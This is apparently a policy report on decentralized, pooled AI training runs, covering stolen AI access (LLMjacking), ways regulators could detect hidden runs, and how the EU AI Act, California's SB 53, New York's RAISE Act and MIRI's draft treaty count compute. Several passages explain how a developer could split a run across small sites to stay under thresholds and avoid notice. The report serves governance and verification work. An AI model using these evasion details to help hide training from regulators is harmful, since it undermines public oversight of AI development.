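The exposed servers add up to a large pool of weak models. The most common size in SentinelLABS's data was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the models were compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. At that precision, a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 7 gigabytes of memory, so a server that runs one may have far too little for GLM-5.3. SentinelLABS thinks the servers are most useful for spam, phishing and disinformation, where the attacker needs volume and the server's owner pays for the electricity. No central action could turn them all off, because they are spread over thousands of networks and nearly a fifth have no identifiable operator.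 But almost half use the same compression format, so one flaw could affect many of them at once.

Open servers may sometimes give strangers access to stronger models. Rapid7 found that 79% of the open servers it studied listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's own cloud, which a stranger might be able to use through the owner's account. Rapid7 did not test this and does not know how many of the servers were logged in.

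Criminals more often get advanced models by stealing access to paid accounts. Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy systems. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the attacks supplied a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a similar service, Jet Night, which Google's security researchers investigated. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

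That is enough traffic to run a large team of agents for a few hours, using better models than any exposed home server can hold. But the victim can cut off access by canceling the keys, which is probably why Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers.

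## How would a pooled training run be noticed?

How easy a pooled run is to notice depends mainly on whether its organizers want to hide it. Open networks recruit in public, so they are easy to find. People who hijack computers have to get past the owners' security teams. A developer who trains in secret can keep each site too small to stand out in a satellite image, so purchases, payments and employees are most likely to reveal the run.

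### Open networks and hijacked machines

Pluralis published a live dashboard of the computing power in its network, and Bittensor records its payments on a public blockchain. Startups in this field also seek investors, and Kryś and colleagues were able to add up their funding from public announcements. The amounts ranged from $5 million for Berkeley Compute to $50 million for Nous Research. They also cite Prime Intellect's aim of training a model as capable as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. A regulator can therefore often learn what an open network hopes to train before the run begins. Such plans may be too optimistic, though. Consilience 40B, the largest pooled run at the end of 2025, did no better than guessing on MMLU.

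Stopping an open run is harder than finding it. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, participants restarted its subnets from the public code. A blockchain account also doesn't show the owner or location of the machines behind it.

If the machines are hijacked, their owners will probably notice first, because the computers slow down or the cloud bill jumps. The owners can shut the thief out without knowing what the machines were computing. But each victim sees only their own small loss, so the authorities might never learn that the thefts were part of a training run unless the victims or their security companies compared cases. Nobody seems to have documented a large training run on stolen hardware, so there are no past cases to show how long one could last.

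### Power, heat and satellite images

Large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding them through news reports and satellite images, then checking permits and company disclosures. Epoch's analysts estimate a site's power use by counting and measuring its cooling fans. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the true cooling capacity can be as little as half or as much as twice the estimate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as extra evidence for checking data center lists of varying accuracy.

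This search can miss even sites that nobody is hiding, because some never appear in the news or in any database. TechSpot reports an Epoch AI estimate that such sites held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered by November 2025. That seems low, because the largest site then held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power, so Epoch AI would have had to map more than 40 sites of that size to locate the other 85%.

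The sites in a secret pooled run would be far smaller than large AI data centers. At about 700 watts each, 16 H100s draw 11 kilowatts, while Amazon's data center in New Carlisle draws about 100,000 times as much. Rahman concludes that heat and electricity use would not reveal a node below the treaty proposal's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten assess how well various methods would detect facilities of 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the smallest of which is about six times the size of a 16-H100 node. They think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they don't completely rule it out.

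Electricity use can also show what a known site is doing. During training, chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging data, which takes less power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The paper then models a meter that measures a whole facility, and concludes that it can detect synchronous training if the operator cannot tamper with it, and that an operator would have to give up a lot to hide the signal. But the meter only detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle also sets it off.

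Chips within one node of a pooled run still synchronize at every step, so each site should show some of this pattern. But inspectors would have to find a site before installing a meter there, so the method is more useful for checking that a registered data center has not joined a pooled run than for finding unregistered ones.

### Traffic and usage records

Internet traffic is a weak signal, because encryption hides its content and its volume can be low and irregular.

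Cloud providers have better information about the chips they rent out. They record how heavily each customer uses the chips and how much data moves between chips. In 2025, Transformer described a proposal for providers to share this information through a government program, so that a customer could not escape notice by dividing a run among several providers. For this to work, the providers would have to recognize that several accounts belonged to one customer. They would still learn nothing about chips that a developer owns, as in Rahman's scenario.

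Inspectors could ask registered data centers to account for their computing time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, describes a process in which a data center records its chips' activities, inspectors check the records (partly by rerunning some of the work), and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a banned run. The records might also be implausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

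Pooling makes this kind of accounting harder, because small unexplained amounts at many sites can add up. Over 100 days at 40% utilization, a data center with 5,000 H100s performs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors could not account for 2% of that, the gap would be 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's treaty proposal would ban training. The combined gap from three such data centers could pass that limit, and the gap from 30 could pass 10²⁵ FLOP, ignoring any losses from pooling.

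Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 AI chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. Exempting small data centers would be convenient, but if a state with ample resources might cheat, they say, inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. They would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret buildings, because few companies make AI chips and distributed training lets many buildings train one model together.

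### Would anyone notice the purchases?

Transformer's article argues that governments should be able to track who is training frontier models. It draws partly on interviews with the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think fears about decentralized training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even across all their sites, so a government has few buyers to watch. Anyone else would have to spend millions or billions of dollars on data centers, each still too big to keep secret. Connecting them would also take large amounts of optical fiber, and the construction would be easy to track.

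The point about ownership still holds. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and an outsider would still find it very hard to assemble a run as large as Grok 4's unnoticed. The argument is weaker for smaller runs. Covenant-72B's contributors have since trained a large model over ordinary internet connections, with no new fiber. In Rahman's simulation, 544 chips at 34 sites reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and far more than a dozen companies could afford the $31 million of hardware. Transformer itself warned that a shift to reinforcement learning, which requires less communication, could make runs harder to track.

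Chip purchases have also been harder to track than the article suggests. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) that reached the Chinese company Huawei through front companies, despite US sanctions. Nobody in government noticed the breach. The research firm TechInsights discovered it by examining a Huawei chip, after millions had already shipped, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

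IAPS says smugglers also probably brought hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips into China within two years. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* cites reports of at least eight networks that each made deals worth over $100 million, more than three times the cost of Rahman's $31 million run. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. These cases eventually came to light, but a developer only needs to avoid notice until the training is finished.

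Koopmanschap and Barten consider about a million chips untraceable. That roughly limits the size of a hidden cluster, but it is still about 1,800 times as many chips as the $31 million run needs.

Payments might reveal a developer when the chips do not. Rahman estimates that matching the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take 625 sites and $441 million of hardware. He thinks investigators would easily detect a private organization spending that much in a market economy, as they already detect people who split bank transfers to stay below reporting limits. The smuggling cases give some reason to doubt that detection would be easy. At the low end of his range, spending $1.6 million on a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could pass for an ordinary business purchase.

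### More sites, more people who could talk

A pooled run needs people to buy, install and maintain equipment at every site, and Rahman points out that any of them could report it. A centralized cluster can be run by a small team in one secure building. In its April 2026 preview of his study, MIRI wrote that a pooled run would take tens of thousands of nodes, all visited by technicians. The study's configurations have between 2 and 4,706 nodes, so the preview overstated the risk of exposure.

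A simple formula shows how the risk grows. If each of n sites has an independent chance p of exposure during the run, then:

chance that at least one site is exposed = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody has measured p, so the table shows two made-up values for the numbers of sites in Rahman's study.

| Sites | Equivalent compute of the run | If p is 1% | If p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 29% | 3% |
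| 101 | Same as GPT-4 | 64% | 10% |
| 625 | Same as Llama 3.1 405B | Over 99% | 46% |
| 4,706 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 99% | 99% |

The largest runs would very likely lose at least one site to detection, even if each site were well hidden. Whether the 34-site run would lose one depends almost entirely on p.

In practice, the sites' chances of being discovered would not be independent. One technician may look after many sites, and all of them may depend on the same supplier, bank and managers. If the only risk were that an accountant at headquarters might talk, 625 sites would be no more likely to be discovered than 34. Shared risks make it less likely than the table suggests that any site is discovered, but more likely that the others are discovered if one is.

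Rahman notes that a longer run gives inspectors and informants more time to notice it, while a faster run needs more sites. Finishing in half the time takes at least twice as many sites, so the two effects would roughly cancel out if the risk at each site grew only with time. But installation also adds a risk at every site, which favors fewer sites and a longer run.

Finding one site may not be enough to stop the run. Rahman argues that a single node can yield evidence that exposes the whole operation, but warns that a regulator might not be able to prove that the node is part of a larger operation. Under the treaty proposal, anyone may keep 16 H100s without registering them, and MIRI expects the owner of a discovered node to deny wrongdoing. Staff at the node may not know where the other sites are. The run can also continue without the node, because methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo tolerate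 the loss of nodes. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

### Paying people to report

Governments can encourage insiders to talk by paying them. Rahman's model for this is the whistleblower program of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. A whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects. By the end of September 2023, the program had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. IAPS says existing research tentatively suggests that the program has reduced fraud in financial reporting and deterred insider trading.

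The program also receives a lot of useless information. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from just two people. The rewards are unpredictable too. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports that awards fell from $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that awards for fiscal year 2026 had reached $88 million by August.

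The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar program for violations of US export controls. It would pay the same 10% to 30%, protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and require a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. Foreigners could claim rewards, which matters because most violations happen abroad. Some insiders already come forward. In March 2025, Singapore arrested three people over AI servers worth $390 million after an anonymous tip, according to IAPS.

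The Senate unanimously passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on May 20, 2026, but it has not become law. wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, lists it as "held at the desk" in the House of Representatives, meaning the House has received it but not acted on it. A House committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, but does not name this whistleblower bill among them. For now, informants have to use older programs. The National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists several, including one at the Treasury for violations of sanctions and money-laundering laws.

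The act would help expose a pooled run only if somebody had exported its chips illegally. In that case, the fine could be up to twice the value of the transaction. For $31 million of hardware, the maximum fine would be $62 million, and the reward would be between $6 million and $19 million. A technician who knew about only one of the 34 sites could report about $900,000 of hardware, for a reward of between $180,000 and $540,000 unless the tip led investigators to the rest. Splitting a run therefore creates more potential informants but reduces the reward most of them could expect. IAPS also notes that small foreign middlemen may be unable to pay large fines, and informants get no reward without a fine.

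Rahman wants a program like the SEC's whistleblower program for unauthorized training runs. It would need a law with heavy penalties. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not reach the threshold at which the SEC pays whistleblowers.

### Short-notice inspections

MIRI's treaty proposal would let the United States and China inspect suspected or randomly chosen sites at short notice. Rahman cites an arms-control precedent, the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities. The New START treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but they stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Rahman incorrectly says that the inspections took place 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

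New START inspectors visited bases that the other side had declared, so their record is weak evidence about finding undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member used that right in the convention's first 25 years.

Random inspections would rarely find a pooled run. If the million or so unaccounted-for chips were in groups of 16, there would be 62,500 groups. Even if inspectors had a list of the addresses and visited 18 a year for two years, their chance of reaching at least one of the 34 sites in the $31 million run would be about 2%. To do better, they would need leads from informants, financial investigators or intelligence agencies.

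Baker and colleagues also treat inspections as one part of a larger system. They suggest using satellite and infrared images to identify suspicious sites, and asking suppliers of specialized data-center equipment about their customers. But they acknowledge that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites, and that the growing success of decentralized training makes this harder. Small sites also look less unusual from above and need less specialized equipment.

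### Private groups and states

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on connection speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
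| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These are Rahman's own judgments, since nobody has tried any of the measures on a secret pooled run. Of the measures he recommends, whistleblower programs have the widest gap between the two ratings. Someone working for a private company can report it to the authorities and claim a reward, but someone working on a secret government project may have nobody safe to tell. A foreign whistleblower program would struggle to reach or protect them.

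A state can also pay for the chips out of a secret budget and refuse to admit inspectors, though refusing would arouse suspicion. Rahman accepts that no single measure would defeat a determined state, but believes that the recommended measures, combined with ordinary intelligence work, could expose its project. He does not estimate how likely they would be to succeed, or how much of the training would be finished before the project was discovered.

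## Do existing rules count small sources together?

Rules that set a training threshold generally add up the compute behind a model wherever the chips are, so a developer who divides a run among many sites still has to comply. Cluster thresholds usually count only hardware in one building or connected by very fast links, so hardware pooled over the internet can stay below them. This weakens the training threshold too, because a regulator who doesn't know about the hardware may never learn of the run.

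| Rule | Training threshold | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Added duties | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Added duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Added duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for fine-tuning | Ban | Proposal |

### What the European Union adds up

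The AI Act bases its threshold on "cumulative" training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness.

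Total compute includes all the chips, wherever they are. If the chips have different speeds, the developer uses a weighted average. If the number of chips changes, as it would in a network whose machines join and leave, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. Spreading the work over several years doesn't reduce the total either, because the Commission treats the main training run and everything the same provider later does to the model as one life cycle.

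When a developer merges several sets of weights, the compute used to train each set counts. This seems to cover both the replicas in a DiLoCo run and the separately trained experts in a model like FlexOlmo.

Developers must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including data they throw away. If a model produces 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. In a run like INTELLECT-2, where scattered machines did four times as much computing as the training machines, this rule would make the total about five times the training machines' share. But the European Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, so an open project that published its samples might be able to leave out the compute used to generate them.

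A developer who uses distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, is also exempt from counting the compute that trained the teacher. Generating a billion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter teacher takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the EU threshold. The student may therefore gain much of its ability from compute that isn't counted in its total.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notice is often due before training starts. Rahman's 34-node run would pass the threshold after about 270 days, but its developer would know from the start that the full run would use 2.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

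These duties apply only to a provider, meaning someone who develops a model (or has one developed) and places it on the EU market. Using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A group that trained a model secretly in another country and never offered or used it in the EU would probably have no duties under the act.

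The threshold creates a presumption, which a provider can try to rebut with evidence such as test scores. This could help the developer of a pooled model, because such models are usually weaker than their operation counts suggest. The provider bears the burden of proof and must comply with the duties while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. It could use this power against a small but dangerous pooled model if it knew the model existed.

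### When a pool starts from someone else's model

The EU's accounting is weaker when a group downloads an open-weight model and pools only the post-training. The European Commission considers the group a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the group can neither find nor estimate that figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, about seven times the compute of the whole Covenant-72B run.

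For very large models, the limit is even higher. Meta trained its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a pool could use almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it and stay below one third of the original training compute. Training a new model with that much compute would trigger the presumption of systemic risk.

The European Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. It calls the one-third figure indicative, and the test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Post-training brings large improvements for little compute, so a pool could improve a model a lot while staying well below the limit.

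The one-third test also compares a single modification with the original model. If three unrelated groups each added a fifth of the original compute in turn, each would be below the limit, even though together they had added 60%. The Commission could still look at the actual change in the model, but it would first have to find out what each group had done.

### California and New York

The two state laws use almost the same formula. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Neither law limits the period over which operations are added up or counts sites separately. A pooled run would need about 200 times Covenant-72B's compute to reach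 this threshold.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier version also covered models distilled from frontier models, but that lawmakers removed that coverage. A group could therefore distill a model from a frontier model's answers without being covered by the law, as long as its own training stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

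Both states impose most of their duties only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is a business that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. Independent contributors to a pool would not normally be affiliates, so their compute would be counted together but their revenue probably would not.

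A smaller frontier developer still has to publish basic information about its model, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies its main fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, only to large developers. A startup or volunteer network that managed to train a frontier model would therefore have legal duties but face little penalty for ignoring them.

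California's lawmakers acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is the main difficulty with a pooled run.

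### Who is responsible when hundreds contribute?

Adding up the compute is useful only if somebody has to report the total. According to the European Commission, if a consortium has several people or organizations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider, though in some cases the consortium itself may be.

This works well for most of the pooled runs so far. Pluralis kept close control of its Pluralis-8B run, so it would be the obvious provider. Covenant AI would be the natural choice for Covenant-72B. That model used more than 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally considers a language model general-purpose. Whoever placed it on the EU market would therefore have some basic duties, such as a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below that level.

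Models under a free and open-source license are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Alexander Long has proposed a network whose contributors would own shares in a model and sell access to it. That model would not qualify for the exemption, because the exemption requires public weights and free use.

The answer is less clear for a network without a coordinator, such as the Bittensor subnets that participants restarted after Covenant AI left. The New York and California laws both apply to a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. If each contributor counted as a separate person, the laws might not apply to anyone in a large pool. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which could make the contributors one developer. California's act does not list "person" among its definitions, so a court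 would have to look to other state law.

Even New York's wording leaves practical problems. It doesn't specify which member of a group must publish the report, and some members may be anonymous or know little about the model. People who joined for a week might not expect to answer for a year-long run. Jurisdiction is less of an obstacle, since the act covers models developed even partly in New York, and a single node there might be enough. A regulator would still have to identify someone to hold responsible.

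### How US rules defined a cluster

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A cluster had to be capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the precision. Its machines also had to be in one data center, on a network faster than 100 gigabits a second (Gbit/s). In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule to carry out the order. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) raises the minimum network speed to 300 Gbit/s but drops the condition that the machines be in one place. Rahman gives 300 Gbit/s for both the order and the proposed rule, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) confirms that the order's figure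 was 100.

Both versions counted machines that were "transitively connected", so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster. Without the single-site condition, the proposed rule could have covered several data centers joined by fast optical fiber. It would not have covered Rahman's scenario, because the sites' 100-megabit links are 3,000 times slower than the proposed minimum.

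Commerce never finalized the rule, but its training threshold would have applied to a pooled run of any kind. The Federal Register notice defines a company to include "any other organized group of persons", and individuals would also have had to report. But the rule would have covered only US citizens, permanent residents, US organizations and people in the United States. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded either threshold.

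### MIRI's networked clusters

MIRI's draft treaty, which Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025, has a far lower cluster threshold. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about 6,000 times less than the American figure. MIRI counts chips as one cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their machines have a combined bandwidth of more than 25 Gbit/s.
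- Their owners network them to perform workloads together.

The third condition covers a pooled run at any connection speed, so 34 nodes that train one model over home internet connections count as a single cluster, which their owner must register. The treaty would prohibit an unregistered pooled run as an unregistered cluster and, above 10²⁴ FLOP, also as a banned training run.

The rule's weakness is enforcement. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links in AI data centers but faster than almost any home connection, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. An inspector can measure the speed of a site's links and count its chips, but would find it much harder to establish whether the site is working with 33 others.

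A single exempt cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40% utilization, would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, the point at which the treaty would require monitoring of a training run. It could reach the 10²³ limit on fine-tuning in about six months. Two such clusters could do so in about three months, and reinforcement learning is easy to split between machines. The cluster threshold therefore does less to prevent dangerous post-training than to prevent a large main training run.

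### Why MIRI added a memory limit

In April 2026, MIRI proposed to count a cluster if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Rahman reports that every earlier cluster threshold, proposed or enacted, was based on computing power alone.

A node's memory limits the size of the model it can train. A node of 50 A100s stays under the original limit but has more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman calculates that the memory limit would reduce the largest model that fits on an unregistered node from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. The developer would then have to overtrain the smaller model or split a larger one between nodes, and both waste compute.

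Rahman's study and the earlier MIRI blog post both estimate that a developer would need about five times as many nodes. The study estimates that costs would rise by roughly 50%, and the post estimates that they would nearly double, but these figures may be for runs of different sizes.

The number of nodes could rise much more than the cost because each node would be smaller. The memory limit reduces the largest unregistered node from 50 A100s to 16, so five times as many nodes would contain only 1.6 times as many chips (5 × 16 ÷ 50). If the cost of each chip and its supporting equipment stayed the same, the total cost would rise by 60%, which is between the two published estimates. The extra sites may matter more than the extra cost because they make the run easier to notice.

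Rahman considers the burden on others small because workstations and ordinary eight-chip servers would stay below the limit. An eight-H100 server, with 640 gigabytes of memory, would stay below it, but some newer servers would not. A server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips has 1,536 gigabytes, so the amendment would require the owner of just one to register it, even though it has the computing power of fewer than 11 H100s.

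The wording also makes it unclear whether the limit covers desktop computers. MIRI describes the limit as applying to high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind in data-center chips, but the amended definition refers to "accelerator memory". Sixteen of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktops, enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, together have about 2,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory and the computing power of roughly two H100s. They would be exempt if only high-bandwidth memory counts, but their owner might have to register them if ordinary memory counts too. MIRI designed the limit to restrict training, so it may not have intended to cover machines that are useful mainly for running models.

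### How other fields add up small amounts

Banks, nuclear inspectors and regulators of radioactive materials have all had to deal with small amounts that add up to large ones. Their methods offer useful precedents, but each depends on something that a pooled training run may lack.

**Cash.** American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A bank must treat several smaller transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Since 1986, it has been a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. The offense, called structuring, can bring up to five years in prison.

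A similar offense would add little to the three AI laws, because splitting a training run does not take it below their thresholds. It would be more useful for cluster thresholds and for customer checks by cloud providers, where splitting can avoid a duty. Prosecutors would have to prove the purpose of the split, and AI developers often have innocent reasons for using several sites, such as a shortage of electricity. Rahman's developer might find it harder to give such a reason, since the small sites would cost about three times as much as one large site.

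The comparison with banking fails when the developer owns the chips. Authorities learn about cash transactions because banks report them, but there is no third party to report how a developer uses its own computers. The law against structuring has also hurt innocent people. In 2017, a Treasury inspector general found that most of the structuring seizures in its sample involved money from legal businesses.

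**Nuclear material.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A thief or a government might take it all at once or remove a few grams at a time, so inspectors check the accounts of each plant at regular intervals:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

They also follow the running total, because small losses in each period can add up to enough for a bomb, as can measurement errors. In 2003, Japan disclosed that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of all that its Tokai plant had separated since 1977. It later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms, still enough for seven bombs by the IAEA's measure, though there was no evidence of theft. Inspectors of data centers would have the same problem with small amounts of unexplained computing time.

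The IAEA also limits the total amount each country can exempt, which MIRI's cluster definition does not. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a country can exempt a total of up to one kilogram of plutonium and similar material from inspection, however many laboratories hold it. A compute treaty could likewise limit each country's total of unregistered chips, but somebody would first have to count those chips, which would remove much of the convenience of exempting them.

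Computing time is harder to audit than plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium again if the records look wrong, but a finished computation leaves only records and perhaps a model, which somebody can copy and hide. The IAEA also starts from a list of declared plants, but the organizers of a secret pooled computation would not declare their sites.

**Radioactive sources.** Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources that are fairly harmless singly but dangerous in quantity. American rules add them up by dividing the activity of each material, A, by the limit for that material, L:

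A₁ ÷ L₁ + A₂ ÷ L₂ + …

Strict security rules apply once a site's holdings, each measured as a percentage of the limit for that material, add up to 100%. A site with 60% of the limit for one material and 50% of the limit for another is therefore covered, even though it is below both limits. MIRI's amendment is more lenient because it sets separate limits for computing power and memory, so a cluster at 90% of both would remain exempt.

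The American rules add sources together only if someone could reach them all by breaking through a single barrier, such as a locked door. That makes sense for theft, because a thief has to collect the material, but the chips in a pooled run can work together without being in the same place.

Buyers can also collect small amounts from several sellers. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had set up a fake company, obtained a license, and got sellers to commit to several smaller amounts that together reached a more dangerous category. The investigators succeeded in one of three attempts. Each seller could see that the company had a license, but not what it had ordered elsewhere.

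**Chip exports.** A January 2025 US rule on AI chip exports came closest to dealing with small purchases of computing power. Most buyers outside countries under an arms embargo could receive chips equivalent to about 1,700 H100s per calendar year without a license. The Biden administration wanted to spare universities, hospitals and other ordinary customers from licensing. The limit applied to all of a recipient's orders combined, so splitting an order among several sellers did not raise it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule.

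Two recipients at the exemption's limit of 1,700 H100s could together pass the EU threshold, since each would perform about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days at 40% utilization. The rule did not add up orders from separate recipients, and these small orders did not count toward the national limits it set for many countries. To add up the orders, officials would have needed to know that the recipients were working together or had the same owner.

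### Does pooling make training thresholds pointless?

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, argued in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that decentralized training might undermine compute thresholds. He starts with a more general problem. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, but raising it to spare them means missing smaller models that have become dangerous through better methods. He points out that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests within 18 months of its release. A threshold based on training compute also leaves out the compute that some models use to improve their answers by reasoning for longer.

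He thinks pooling makes this worse because a developer can divide 10²⁶ operations among many places and hide the full scale of the work from the government. He gives the example of a rule that requires data centers to check the identity of customers who use enough compute to train a large model. A developer could keep its use of each data center below the limit, and it would know from the published limit how small to make each part.

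Ball didn't know whether developers could train one model across data centers with different owners or on different types of chip, and he thought a project on the scale of Folding@home was unlikely. Later experiments have settled some of these doubts. Covenant-72B combined hardware from independent owners, and Google has trained a model on two generations of its chips at once. But these runs were far smaller than 10²⁶ operations. Rahman estimates that a run of that size would cost $3.8 billion, which suggests that very few groups could afford one.

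His example also shows that the gap in the rules is the threshold for checking customers, which applies to each data center separately. If several data centers each do part of a run of more than 10²⁶ operations, it's possible that none of them has to check the customer, but the developer still has to comply with California's law. Pooling makes it easier for a developer that is willing to break that law to ignore it. An open network that recruits in public, or a company that wants to sell its model, has much less opportunity to hide.

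Heim and Koessler accept many of the same weaknesses in their case for using thresholds as a first filter. Replacing the compute threshold with a test of dangerous capabilities would not solve the problem of secret runs, because a regulator can't test a model it doesn't know about.

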